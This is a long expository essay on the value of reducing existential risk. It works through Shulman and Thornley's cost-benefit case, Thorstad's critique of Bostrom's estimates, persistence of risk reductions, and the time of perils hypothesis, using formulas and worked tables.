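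Some reductions in risk may be worth their cost even if we ignore the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use for road safety and pollution and apply it to global catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, whether or not humanity recovers. Using Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%), they put the risk of such a catastrophe at at least 17% over a hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade would then be about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

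Shulman and Thornley then propose a ten-year programme for the United States government. It includes vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, measures to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

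- A global catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. For 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- American agencies value a life saved according to what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range is $7 million, which gives a total of $1.27 trillion.
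- Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so their share of the benefit is about $517 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even if only the last figure counts. Shulman and Thornley also regard these assumptions as cautious. The benefit is more than twenty times the cost with their best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

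The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and claiming that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgement, and they acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme would not cover its cost if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. The pandemic measures have separate support, because Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

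This argument is stronger if present risk is high, because the same absolute reduction is then a smaller share of the risk. Cutting this decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points means removing about a twentieth of it if the risk is 1.85%, which seems achievable, but half of it if the risk is only 0.2%. High risk in later centuries does little to offset this, because what living people would lose in a catastrophe hardly depends on how dangerous the 25th century will be. The 17% estimate may be too high for this purpose, because Ord's figures for AI and pandemics include existential catastrophes that leave most people alive. However, they also exclude pandemics that kill billions but allow humanity to recover.

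Thorstad allows for arguments of this kind and disputes only the astronomical value thesis. He says that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and that his models give little reason to doubt them. He also has some sympathy for Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe.

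The value of the distant future would still affect how much governments should do to reduce existential risk. Shulman and Thornley think that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much as one that gives overwhelming weight to future generations. Under the second policy, governments might also pay researchers to avoid slightly risky technologies, and might build sealed underground colonies whose residents could restart civilisation. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund such refuges only as far as voters are willing to pay for them. A refuge does almost nothing for the people outside it, so its value depends mainly on how long the survivors' descendants could be expected to survive.

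## How long a reduction in risk lasts

The cap of one century's value applies to actions that make only the present century safer. Other actions might protect people for much longer. Their value depends on how long the protection lasts and how dangerous the world is after it ends.

### From one century to all of them

Suppose an action removes all existential risk for N centuries, and the risk then returns to its old level. In the Simple Model, humanity is certain to gain N centuries, each worth v, and afterwards has the same prospects as it has today, so the action is worth Nv. An institution that abolished existential risk for 500 years, far more than anyone expects of a real institution, would be worth five centuries of human life.

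Now suppose an action cuts risk by a fraction f in every century, from r to (1 − f)r. The value of the world rises from v/r − v to v/((1 − f)r) − v, so the action is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r

*High risk, low reward* shows that even a permanent reduction in risk may have modest value if risk starts high. In its example, risk starts at 20% per century. Permanently cutting that risk by 10%, to 18%, adds only as much value as five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by 90%, to 2%, adds as much as 45 centuries.

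The value given by the formula has no upper limit, because dividing the remaining risk by ten makes the expected future about ten times as long. A 90% cut leaves a risk of 2% per century. A 99% cut leaves 0.2% and is worth 495 centuries, and a 99.9% cut leaves 0.02% and is worth 4,995. Removing all risk forever would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it. To gain a million centuries, an action would have to hold risk at about one in a million per century forever.

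Some reductions in risk fall between these cases and last for N centuries. If humanity survives that long, a permanent reduction has the same expected value from then on as it had at the start, while a temporary one adds nothing more. The value of the temporary reduction is therefore the value of the permanent one multiplied by the chance that humanity, at the reduced risk, dies out within N centuries.

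| How long the cut lasts | 10% cut, risk of 20% | 90% cut, risk of 20% | 10% cut, risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.1v | 0.9v | 0.1v |
| 10 centuries | 0.48v | 8.2v | 0.99v |
| 100 centuries | 0.56v | 39v | 9.2v |
| 1,000 centuries | 0.56v | 45v | 46v |
| Forever | 0.56v | 45v | 56v |

If existential risk is 20% per century, making a 10% relative reduction last longer than ten centuries adds little value, because humanity will probably have died out by then. If the risk is 0.2% per century, the same relative reduction is worth more than ninety times as much if it lasts a hundred centuries instead of one.

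### Persistence measured in years

Most real policies last for less than a century. In his report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán calls the duration of an action's effect its persistence. He suggests that a law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years, until a new government repeals it, while a shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

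He calculates the value of cutting extinction risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for periods of one to 2,000 years. He measures this value in years of the world as it is now, which the table converts into shorter units of time. In one column the risk stays at about 0.22% a year (20% per century) forever, and in the other it starts high and then falls.

| Persistence | Value if risk stays constant | Value if risk is high, then low |
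|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53 minutes | 16 hours |
| 5 years | 4.4 hours | 3.2 days |
| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days |
| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days |

If risk is constant, the value of a reduction rises almost in proportion to how long it lasts for the first 50 years, and more slowly after that. A reduction that lasts 2,000 years adds less than half again to the value of one that lasts 500, and one that lasts forever would add only a few more hours. Later years add less because protection in the distant future helps only if humanity survives until then.

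Muñoz Morán suspects that reductions in risk rarely last more than 50 years. Some actions might reduce risk a lot for a short time and others a little for a long time, but he thinks few would reduce it a lot for a long time, because politics and technology change. Someone else might also have taken the same step later. If an action protects people for ten years, but another group would have done the same thing in year five, the action's own contribution is less than ten years of protection. He offers the 50-year figure as a hypothesis and leaves the evidence for later research.

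Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the report, concludes that reducing risk has great value only if the reduction lasts a relatively long time. But the table also shows that a single year of protection is worth about eighteen times as much if risk later falls. In another of Muñoz Morán's examples, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the annual risk is 0.22% for a century and 0.01% afterwards. Halving the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years, compared with about 2.5 years if the risk stayed at 0.22%.

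### Whether later generations would keep risk low

A reduction that lasts for thousands of centuries would need the cooperation of people not yet born. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today, or their successors, will still exist in millions of years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, describes sustaining the reduction as a problem of coordination between generations. Each generation would bear the full burden of its own caution but only a tiny part of the loss from a catastrophe, because most of that loss would fall on its descendants. No generation can punish a later one for carelessness, and a few careless generations can do great harm. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for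 it.

Ord called this discussion very good in online comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. As one remedy, he has proposed a constitution for humanity that sets a finite budget of existential risk for all generations together and allows each generation a smaller share than the one before. If every generation obeyed, the risks would add up to a finite total, and humanity would have a chance of lasting forever. But the constitution would need people to enforce it, and Thorstad asks whether it would be right to bind people who had no say in it.

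### Thorstad's objection to Bostrom's sum

In his 2024 journal article *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad mainly objects that well-known estimates treat a brief reduction in risk as if it secured the whole future. He argues that these estimates also confuse cumulative risk with period risk, ignore background risk, and assume too large a population.

Period risk is the hazard rate for one period, such as a century. Cumulative risk, in Thorstad's usage, is the chance of at least one catastrophe over a longer span. Bostrom's estimate that a 10<sup>−8</sup> cut in risk is worth a hundred million lives holds only if the cut is in cumulative risk over a billion years. Thorstad replies that such a cut is large, although it sounds small. For humanity to have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of surviving ten million centuries at a constant risk, that risk can be no higher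 than about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6.) This is about 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many pessimists accept for the present century.

Critics replied that the action itself need not cause this fall in risk. Dan Keys gave an example in the comments on *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* (Eevee and Thorstad 2023), an online version of the argument. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the next billion. Raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01% adds 10<sup>−8</sup> to the chance of surviving throughout. Ord similarly argues that Bostrom needs only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that risk will eventually fall far enough. He notes that the nautilus, or at least its family, has survived for about 500 million years, so very low extinction rates occur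 in nature.

Thorstad conceded to Keys that a constant rate is a poor summary if risk varies a lot between centuries. He added that anyone who expects risk to fall has to argue for it, and that assigning a probability to a model doesn't count as arguing for it.

Keys and Ord are right that later risk can fall for other reasons. But Ord's figure of one in a million helps Bostrom less than it seems to. If humanity has only that chance of lasting a billion years after surviving this century, an action must cut this century's risk by a full percentage point to add 10<sup>−8</sup> to the overall chance of lasting that long. If the chance after surviving this century is 1%, a cut of a ten-thousandth of a point is enough.

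### Reworking an estimate for biological risk

Thorstad's other example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. As he reports it, they consider a programme that costs $250 billion and reduces the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its level. They assume that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of ten billion, so extinction would cost 10<sup>16</sup> years of life. One of their three models expects between 0.00005 and 0.00014 such extinctions per century. At the higher figure, the programme saves

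0.00014 × 0.01 × 10<sup>16</sup> = 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years of life

at a cost of about $18 each. At the lower figure the cost is $50.

The million-year future leaves out background risk, the risk from everything else that might end humanity. Thorstad instead assumes a constant total risk r per century, of which biological risk b is a small part. He reads the estimate as describing a permanent cut in biological risk. Each century contains 10<sup>12</sup> years of life, so a permanent 1% cut adds 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01b/(r(r − 0.01b)) years. He then assumes that the programme lowers risk only in the present century, which reduces the gain to 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01b/r.

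| Cost per year of life saved | Total risk of 20% per century | Total risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 |
| With background risk, permanent cut | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| With background risk, cut in this century only | about $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

If the risk is 20% per century, adding background risk multiplies the cost per year of life by about 400, and limiting the cut to one century multiplies it by another five, for a combined increase of about 2,000 times. If the risk is 1% per century, adding background risk changes nothing, and limiting the cut multiplies the cost by about 100. Thorstad compares these results with the best global health charities, which spend about $100 per year of life. The programme costs less than that in the original estimate and far more after both corrections.

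The split between the two corrections depends on how we read the original. Its formula multiplies the future at stake by the number of extinctions expected in one century, so it can already be taken as a one-century cut in risk. On that reading, its only error is to assume a future of 10,000 centuries, when survival is worth only five at a risk of 20% per century. Correcting this still raises the cost by a factor of 2,000. This supports Ord's remark that he cannot see much difference between the two alleged mistakes. He considers both to be disagreements about future risk, not mathematical mistakes.

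The result also depends on combining a very high total risk with a very low biological one. If we set b to Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics and keep everything else, including a constant 20% total risk, the programme costs about $170 per year of life, which still narrowly misses Thorstad's benchmark.

Ord finds the assumption that high risk will persist more contentious than the assumption of a million-year future. If humanity has even a one-in-400 chance of lasting 500 million years, as the nautilus has, that chance alone adds 1.25 million expected years. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gives a similar reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever make extinction risk negligible, and a 10% chance that, after one catastrophe is averted, nothing else kills everyone before that happens. Together, these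 probabilities reduce the value of averting the catastrophe by only a factor of 100.

Thorstad's corrections are therefore sound if high risk continues, but they remove much less of the value of reducing risk if there is a reasonable chance that risk will fall. One person replying to Bentham's Bulldog points out that the case for reducing risk then also depends on the claim that some future technology will make humanity safe from all the others.

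### Whether averting a catastrophe only postpones it

All these calculations assume that if people avert a catastrophe this century, later centuries are no more dangerous than they would have been otherwise. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, rejects this assumption. He believes the future has astronomical expected value, but he doesn't believe that preventing extinction in the next few decades gains much of it. Preventing extinction makes the worst futures less likely, and he expects their probability to shift mostly to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

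His main evidence is that, as far as he can tell, the measurable benefits of other altruistic interventions, such as global health programmes, disappear within decades or centuries. He sees no reason to expect efforts to reduce extinction risk to be different. He also compares probability to a heavy object, which is harder to move the further it has to go.

Toby Crisford, a commenter on the post, pointed out that a better chance of surviving one year raises the chance of reaching every later year, unless the risk in some other year goes up. So if preventing extinction in 2025 leaves humanity no more likely to reach the distant future, it must make extinction more likely in 2026 or some later year, given that humanity has survived until then. Grilo agreed that his view implies this. With the Simple Model's numbers, if an action halves this century's risk from 20% to 10% and the chance of surviving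 two centuries stays at 64%, the next century's risk must rise from 20% to about 29%.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, objected that brief protection often has lasting effects. Birth takes up about a millionth of a human life, but a few hours of medical care during birth can add decades to that life. In the same way, a five-year programme that prevents extinction can make every later century of human history possible.

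Grilo answered that the periods in question are far shorter relative to the future at stake. He added that a person who is a thousandth of a second from being shot has almost no life expectancy to protect. But life expectancy is that low only if death is nearly certain. Someone with a one-in-five chance of being shot still has most of a normal life expectancy, and removing the danger restores the rest.

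Which of them is right depends on the danger:

- If people deflect an asteroid, the next one is no more likely to strike. Survival persists, and the standard calculation applies.
- If a ban delays a dangerous technology by ten years and changes nothing else, humanity meets the same danger later. The ban gains about ten years, as Grilo expects. If people use the delay to make the technology safer, part of the gain lasts.
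- If a treaty prevents one nuclear war but the weapons and quarrels remain, some of the wars it prevents will happen later and others never will.

If some averted catastrophes soon return and others do not, the action that averted them loses some of its long-term value but rarely all of it. If nine out of ten return, it keeps about a tenth. Its value would fall from astronomical to ordinary only if nearly all of them returned, and the fading benefits of health programmes are weak evidence that they would. Those benefits fade partly because the people saved eventually die of something else and because other countries catch up, whereas nobody would be left to catch up after extinction.

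Crisford agreed with the claim in Grilo's title, but for a different reason. He argued that the future has astronomical expected value only if risk is tiny in most centuries, which leaves little risk to remove in a typical century. In his view, reducing risk today can be astronomically valuable only if the present is an exception, with risk that is high now but will soon become tiny if humanity survives.

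## Origins and versions of the time of perils hypothesis

The belief that humanity is living through an exceptionally dangerous period is older than the models that depend on it. The astronomer Carl Sagan named the period the "time of perils" and came to the idea by thinking about life on other planets.

### From Sagan to Ord

Sagan's essay *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, written for the magazine *Cosmic Search*, estimates that our galaxy contains about a million civilisations capable of radio astronomy. He called such estimates little better than guesses, partly because nobody knows how long technical civilisations last. A radio message from one of them would therefore be valuable even before anyone decoded it. The senders would probably be far more advanced than we are, so the message would prove that a civilisation can survive what he called "technological adolescence".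 We still would not learn how many civilisations had failed for each one that survived, because those that have destroyed themselves send no messages.

In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) used "the time of perils" for the stage when intelligent beings discover science and, with it, the power to save and take lives on an enormous scale. In his account, some civilisations place limits on what they do and come through safely, while others perish. Sagan said only that this "might be" a familiar progression on many worlds, and he gave no odds.

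Sagan's discussion of asteroids shows what he thought a safe passage would require. An impact that threatens civilisation happens about once every 200,000 years, so humanity must eventually learn to deflect asteroids. But the same technology could push an asteroid towards the Earth. Sagan put the chance that an impact would kill much of humanity in the next century at almost one in a thousand, and he suspected that misuse of the technology was more likely. He therefore wanted people to wait decades, and probably centuries, while they built political institutions that could be trusted with it. After that, they would need to settle the inner Solar System. He introduced this sequence with "I like to think", presenting it as a conditional hope.

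Derek Parfit made bolder claims with less argument. He wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people acted wisely during those centuries. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, notes that Parfit simply asserted this in his written work. In a 2015 talk, Parfit gave the reason that a large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet. Parfit (2017), in *On What Matters*, added that if humanity survives the next few centuries, its descendants "could end these risks by spreading through this galaxy". This forecast is conditional, but it is strong because it allows for risks to end altogether.

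*High risk, low reward* counts Martin Rees among those who consider the present uniquely perilous. However, his estimate of the chance of collapse by 2100 covers only one century, so it is compatible with any level of risk afterwards. Nick Bostrom is optimistic about a humanity that reaches technological maturity in good order. This suggests another way for the danger to end, since such a civilisation would have few dangerous inventions left to make. Bostrom also forecast an end to the decisive period when, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as MacAskill quotes it, he called the arrival of AI far more capable than people "probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether humanity succeeds or fails.

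Toby Ord gave the idea its most detailed form. He calls the era the Precipice and dates it from the first atomic explosion in 1945, when he thinks humanity became a greater threat to itself than nature was. He puts natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020). He estimates existential risk at one in 100 for the twentieth century and one in six for this century. If human power keeps growing faster than wisdom, he expects the risk to keep rising with each century.

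Ord also argues that the Precipice can't last more than a small number of centuries, because humanity will either bring the risk down or be destroyed by it. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of lasting forty centuries, which supports his claim. But this shows only that the era will be short. It gives no reason to expect safety afterwards, because the era could also end in extinction.

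Ord judges that humanity is "likely to make it through" because people create the greatest risks and can therefore reduce them. This shows that safety is achievable, but not that it is likely, since people also create wars and traffic jams and have not managed to stop either. His forecast rests mostly on confidence that people will do what is needed.

### The six claims

The time of perils hypothesis combines several claims:

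1. Existential risk is high now.
2. It was low before.
3. It will fall, if humanity survives.
4. It will fall soon.
5. It will fall very far.
6. It will stay low.

Someone can accept the first three and reject the others. For example, a historian might believe that nuclear weapons ended a long period of low risk and that people will eventually learn to control them, but expect this to take thousands of years. Someone else might expect risk to fall soon, but only to 5% per century, or to fall much further but later rise again.

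The table shows how much depends on the last three claims. Every row assumes that risk is 20% this century, was low in the past and will fall at some point. The last column gives the expected number of full centuries that humanity survives, counting from today. If risk stayed at 20% forever, the number would be 4.

| Risk per century | Claim that fails | Expected full centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | None | 6,401 |
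| 20% for fifty centuries, then 0.01% | It will fall soon | 4.1 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 5% | It will fall very far | 13.6 |
| 20% for two centuries, 0.01% for ten, then 20% again | It will stay low | 10.4 |

If any one of these three claims fails in the way shown, more than 99% of the expected future disappears. Arguments that reducing risk has astronomical value therefore need the strong version of the hypothesis. Evidence that risk will fall at some time and by some amount does not establish that version.

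Humanity's long survival of natural hazards supports the second claim, that risk was low in the past. Past risk does not enter the calculation of the future's value, but low past risk makes today's high risk recent and exceptional. People may infer that a recent danger will also end soon, but this inference is weak, because farming was once new too and has lasted about 10,000 years.

The usual evidence for the first claim even counts against the third. As *High risk, low reward* points out, pessimists think risk is high because technology has given people new destructive powers, and future technology will probably be much more powerful than today's. Unless something else changes, the same reasoning implies that risk will rise. Sagan and Ord both expect greater wisdom to bring that change, but they could be wrong about this even if they are right about the present danger.

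### Other courses that risk could take

If the strong version is false, risk could follow several other courses. In the simplest, risk rose in the twentieth century and stays at the higher level. It could also keep rising, and MacAskill notes that later periods might then matter even more than the present one.

Risk might instead oscillate, as it would if new weapons and new defences kept overtaking each other. If it alternated between 20% one century and 0.1% the next, humanity could expect to survive about eight centuries, only twice as many as under a constant 20% risk, because a dangerous century would follow every safe one.

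Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities introduced the Great Filters Hypothesis, which holds that humanity will face one or more separate periods of unusually high risk, each of which might come with a different technology. The time of perils is the special case with only one such period. The report's summary calls the general hypothesis "more plausible" for this reason. This is true in the limited sense that a general claim can't be less probable than one of its special cases, but it isn't evidence about how many periods to expect.

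The number of filters matters more than the fact that there are several. If each filter carries a 20% risk, humanity has a 51% chance of getting through three and an 11% chance of getting through ten. A few extra filters would therefore reduce the value of surviving this century by a modest factor, but with an endless series humanity would never reach lasting safety.

Risk could also decline slowly, with no clear end point. Suppose the risk per century starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its level each century. It would take almost 3,000 years to drop below 1%, but humanity would still have a 12% chance of surviving indefinitely. A slow fall is less damaging than a late one because the risk starts to shrink immediately.

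| Course of risk | Example | Chance of surviving 100 centuries | 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent step up | 20% in every century | 1 in 5 billion | Almost zero |
| Oscillation | 20% and 0.1% in turn | 1 in 74,000 | Almost zero |
| Repeated spikes | Five centuries at 20%, ten centuries apart, and 0.01% otherwise | 32% | 12% |
| Slow decline | 20%, falling by a tenth every century | 12% | 12% |
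| Time of perils | 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 63% | 24% |

These courses are hard to tell apart on present evidence, because all five start with the same risk this century. In each of the last three, high risk eventually stops coming back and humanity has a substantial chance of a very long future, so such a future is possible even if the strong version of the hypothesis is false.

### Dangerous times and influential times

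Parfit called the present the "hinge of history". This is a different idea from the time of perils, though readers often treat the two as the same. A time can be dangerous without giving anyone much influence over the future. If a star were about to explode nearby, the risk of extinction would be very high and nobody could do anything about it.

MacAskill defines how influential a time is as the expected good people can do by spending a given amount of resources then instead of investing them. By this definition, a time could be influential without an unusual risk of extinction. He describes a "Value Lock-In" view, according to which some technology, most likely advanced AI, will let the people or machines in control fix their values for the rest of history.

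The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to spend money now or invest it. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If later opportunities will be as good as today's, an altruist who cares equally about all generations has a strong reason to wait.

MacAskill doubts that the present is the most influential time. If a trillion trillion people will live in the future, the chance that any given person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, before we consider any particular evidence. He also argues that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 had little idea how to improve the distant future. We know more, and our descendants will probably know more still. However, he accepts that today's rapid technological change is unusual, and thinks the most influential people may well live within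 the next few thousand years.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the first argument assumes a huge future, while Parfit's point was that humanity might not get one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are, each has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people alive now or later. Multiplying by 10% gives an overall chance of at least 1 in 77,000, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. The correct method is to calculate the chance for each possible future population and average the results, rather than calculate a single chance from the average population size, so a small probability of early extinction has a large effect.

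Mogensen's reply removes one reason to dismiss the present as unimportant, but it does not show that risk will fall. The time of perils hypothesis can be true even if the present is not the most influential time. Risk could be high now and fall soon, and people in the next century could still do more to reduce it because they know more.

### What existential security requires

Ord calls the condition that should follow the Precipice existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". To reach it, people must get through the immediate dangers and set up lasting safeguards against later ones, including those nobody has yet foreseen. Because Ord counts permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes, a tyranny that made extinction impossible would not qualify as existential security.

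*What is existential security?*, an essay on this part of Ord's book, explains that existential security requires the total risk over all future time to be low. Even a low risk would make catastrophe almost certain eventually if it stayed constant. If risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth of its level every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90%.

This makes existential security more demanding than the low post-peril risk in most versions of the hypothesis. A constant risk of 0.01% per century may be low enough for an argument about value, but it does not provide security. Security also requires more than some chance of lasting forever. The slow decline from 20% gives humanity that chance, but humanity would probably still die out. If security means a 90% chance of permanent survival, humanity would reach it only after almost 3,000 years, when the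 risk had fallen to 1%.

Risk need not keep falling if physics limits how long the future can last. In the essay's example, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. But the risk from every source would have to be that low, and the safeguards would have to last.

Ord gives two reasons why a continuing decline in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. First, some work, such as researching existential risk or building institutions to manage it, reduces the danger in many centuries at once, so constant effort might make the risk fall over time. Second, the number of new dangers may be limited, because technology may reach a ceiling. The first reason holds only if later generations maintain what earlier ones built. A ceiling on technology would stop new dangers from appearing without removing old ones, so the second reason also depends on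 people being able to control the technologies they already have.

A ceiling might also be far off. MacAskill calculates that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow well before then. But this limit allows for dozens of centuries of new technology, while the strong version of the hypothesis requires the danger to end within a few centuries.

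## What a temporary period of high risk does to the calculation

If the danger ends soon, surviving this century gives humanity a good chance of a long and safe future. *High risk, low reward* calculates what that chance is worth by changing the Simple Model's assumption that risk is the same in every century. In the new model, risk is r per century during a perilous period of N centuries, starting with this one, then drops to a lower level, r<sub>l</sub>, and stays there. Each century that humanity survives is still worth v.

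Jebari and Adler note in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025) that people rarely dispute that extinction risk is higher now than ever before. The more controversial part of the hypothesis is when risk will fall (N in the model) and how far (r<sub>l</sub>).

### The value of a future with two levels of risk

After the perilous period, humanity faces a constant risk of r<sub>l</sub>, so the rest of its future has the value that the Simple Model gives for that risk:

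V<sub>SAFE</sub> = v(1 − r<sub>l</sub>)/r<sub>l</sub>

A future in which risk stayed at its post-peril level forever would be worth 999v if that level were 0.1%, and 9,999v if it were 0.01%. If risk instead stayed at r forever, the future would be worth V<sub>PERIL</sub> = v(1 − r)/r, or 4v at a 20% risk.

The perilous period is worth less than V<sub>PERIL</sub> because it ends. In a world where the danger never ended, everything after the first N centuries would be worth (1 − r)<sup>N</sup> × V<sub>PERIL</sub>, since humanity would have to survive those centuries and would then face the same prospects as before. Subtracting this from V<sub>PERIL</sub> leaves the value of the perilous period. The safe future adds V<sub>SAFE</sub> multiplied by the chance of reaching it, so the value of the world is

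V[W] = [1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] × V<sub>PERIL</sub> + (1 − r)<sup>N</sup> × V<sub>SAFE</sub>

The world's expected value is an average of the values of the two futures, weighted by the chance of reaching safety. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, that chance is 64%. The world is then worth 0.36 × 4v + 0.64 × 9,999v, or about 6,401v, and the two perilous centuries contribute less than 2v of that.

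### What one safer century is worth now

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. By the identity that Thorstad credits to Holmes, it is worth V[W] × fr/(1 − r). Multiplying both parts of V[W] by fr/(1 − r) gives

fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup>V<sub>SAFE</sub>

The part before the plus sign is the gain within the perilous period. It is always less than fv, the value of the same cut in risk if high risk lasted forever. The part after the plus sign is the gain from the safe future, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor. This gain equals the extra chance of surviving this century (fr), times the chance of surviving the other N − 1 perilous centuries, times the value of the future that follows.

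For example, suppose the perilous period lasts two centuries with a 20% risk in each, the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century, and an action cuts the first century's risk by a tenth. The gain within the perilous period is 0.1 × 0.36v, or 0.036v. The crucial factor, which is the gain from the centuries after that period, is 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 16v. This is more than 99% of the action's value.

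The formula also agrees with the Simple Model when risk never falls. If r<sub>l</sub> equals r, the two parts add up to exactly fv.

### How short the period must be, and how low the later risk

Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% relative cut in risk for perilous periods of several lengths, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the period. The table gives his results.

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
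|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(The text of the paper's penultimate draft pairs 160 centuries with a post-peril risk of 0.1%. Its table and formula both give 16 centuries at that level, and 160 at 0.01%.)

Thorstad concludes that reducing risk can have astronomical value only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. Each additional perilous century multiplies the crucial factor by 0.8, so it halves about every three centuries and falls to a tenth in about ten. Lowering the later risk tenfold can therefore offset about ten more perilous centuries. If the perilous period lasted fifty centuries, the later risk would have to fall to about one in 45 million per century for the cut to be worth 16v.

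The low figures in the table are also harder to reach than they look. To reach 0.01% per century, risk would have to fall to one two-thousandth of its present level. Ord puts natural risk alone at about 0.01% per century, so human-made risk would have to disappear almost completely unless people also reduced natural risk.

Even if the period of high risk is temporary, very small reductions in risk would save far fewer lives than Bostrom's sum suggests. On his assumptions, v is a billion lives. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and risk then drops to 0.01% per century, a cut of 10<sup>−8</sup> in this century's risk saves about 80,000 lives in expectation. This is 1,600 times the 50 lives that the same cut saves at a constant 20% risk, but less than a thousandth of Bostrom's hundred million. The cut would save a hundred million lives only if risk after the perilous period fell to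 about one in 12.5 million per century.

Thorstad illustrates why it matters that the period is short with two people who each face a 20% chance of death every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. He thinks the person in danger for a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, while the person in danger for a year is so unlikely to survive that they should spend on enjoying the days that remain.

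Removing the first day's danger raises the chance of surviving the weekend from 64% to 80%. If the long life that follows lasts forty years, this adds about 6.4 years of expected life. For the person in danger all year, removing the first day's danger adds only about one day. Fifty dangerous days, matching the fifty periods in Thorstad's table, are enough to make the gain nearly that small. It is then one day within the perilous period and about an hour and a quarter from the forty years after it.

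Like the person facing a dangerous year, humanity would gain much more from reducing the danger throughout the period, or ending it sooner, than from reducing it briefly. If risk eventually falls to 0.01%, a 10% cut that lasts throughout a ten-century perilous period is worth about 301v, compared with 26.9v for a cut in this century alone. A long perilous period is less of an obstacle if people can keep risk down for a thousand years, though Muñoz Morán suspects that few reductions last even fifty years. If the period lasts fifty centuries, a 10% cut throughout it is still worth only 0.9v.

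Shortening the perilous period by a century can be nearly as valuable as making this century safe, because either way humanity has to survive one fewer dangerous century. In the two-century example with a post-peril risk of 0.01%, ending the danger a century early is worth about 1,599v, and removing all of this century's risk is worth about 1,600v.

### When higher risk makes reducing it more valuable

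In the Simple Model, a higher risk leaves the value of a relative reduction unchanged and lowers the value of an absolute one. When Thorstad presented his argument online, he suggested that people who are optimistic about present risk should therefore care more about reducing it than pessimists do. Grilo replied that this does not hold if the perilous period is short and the later risk is low.

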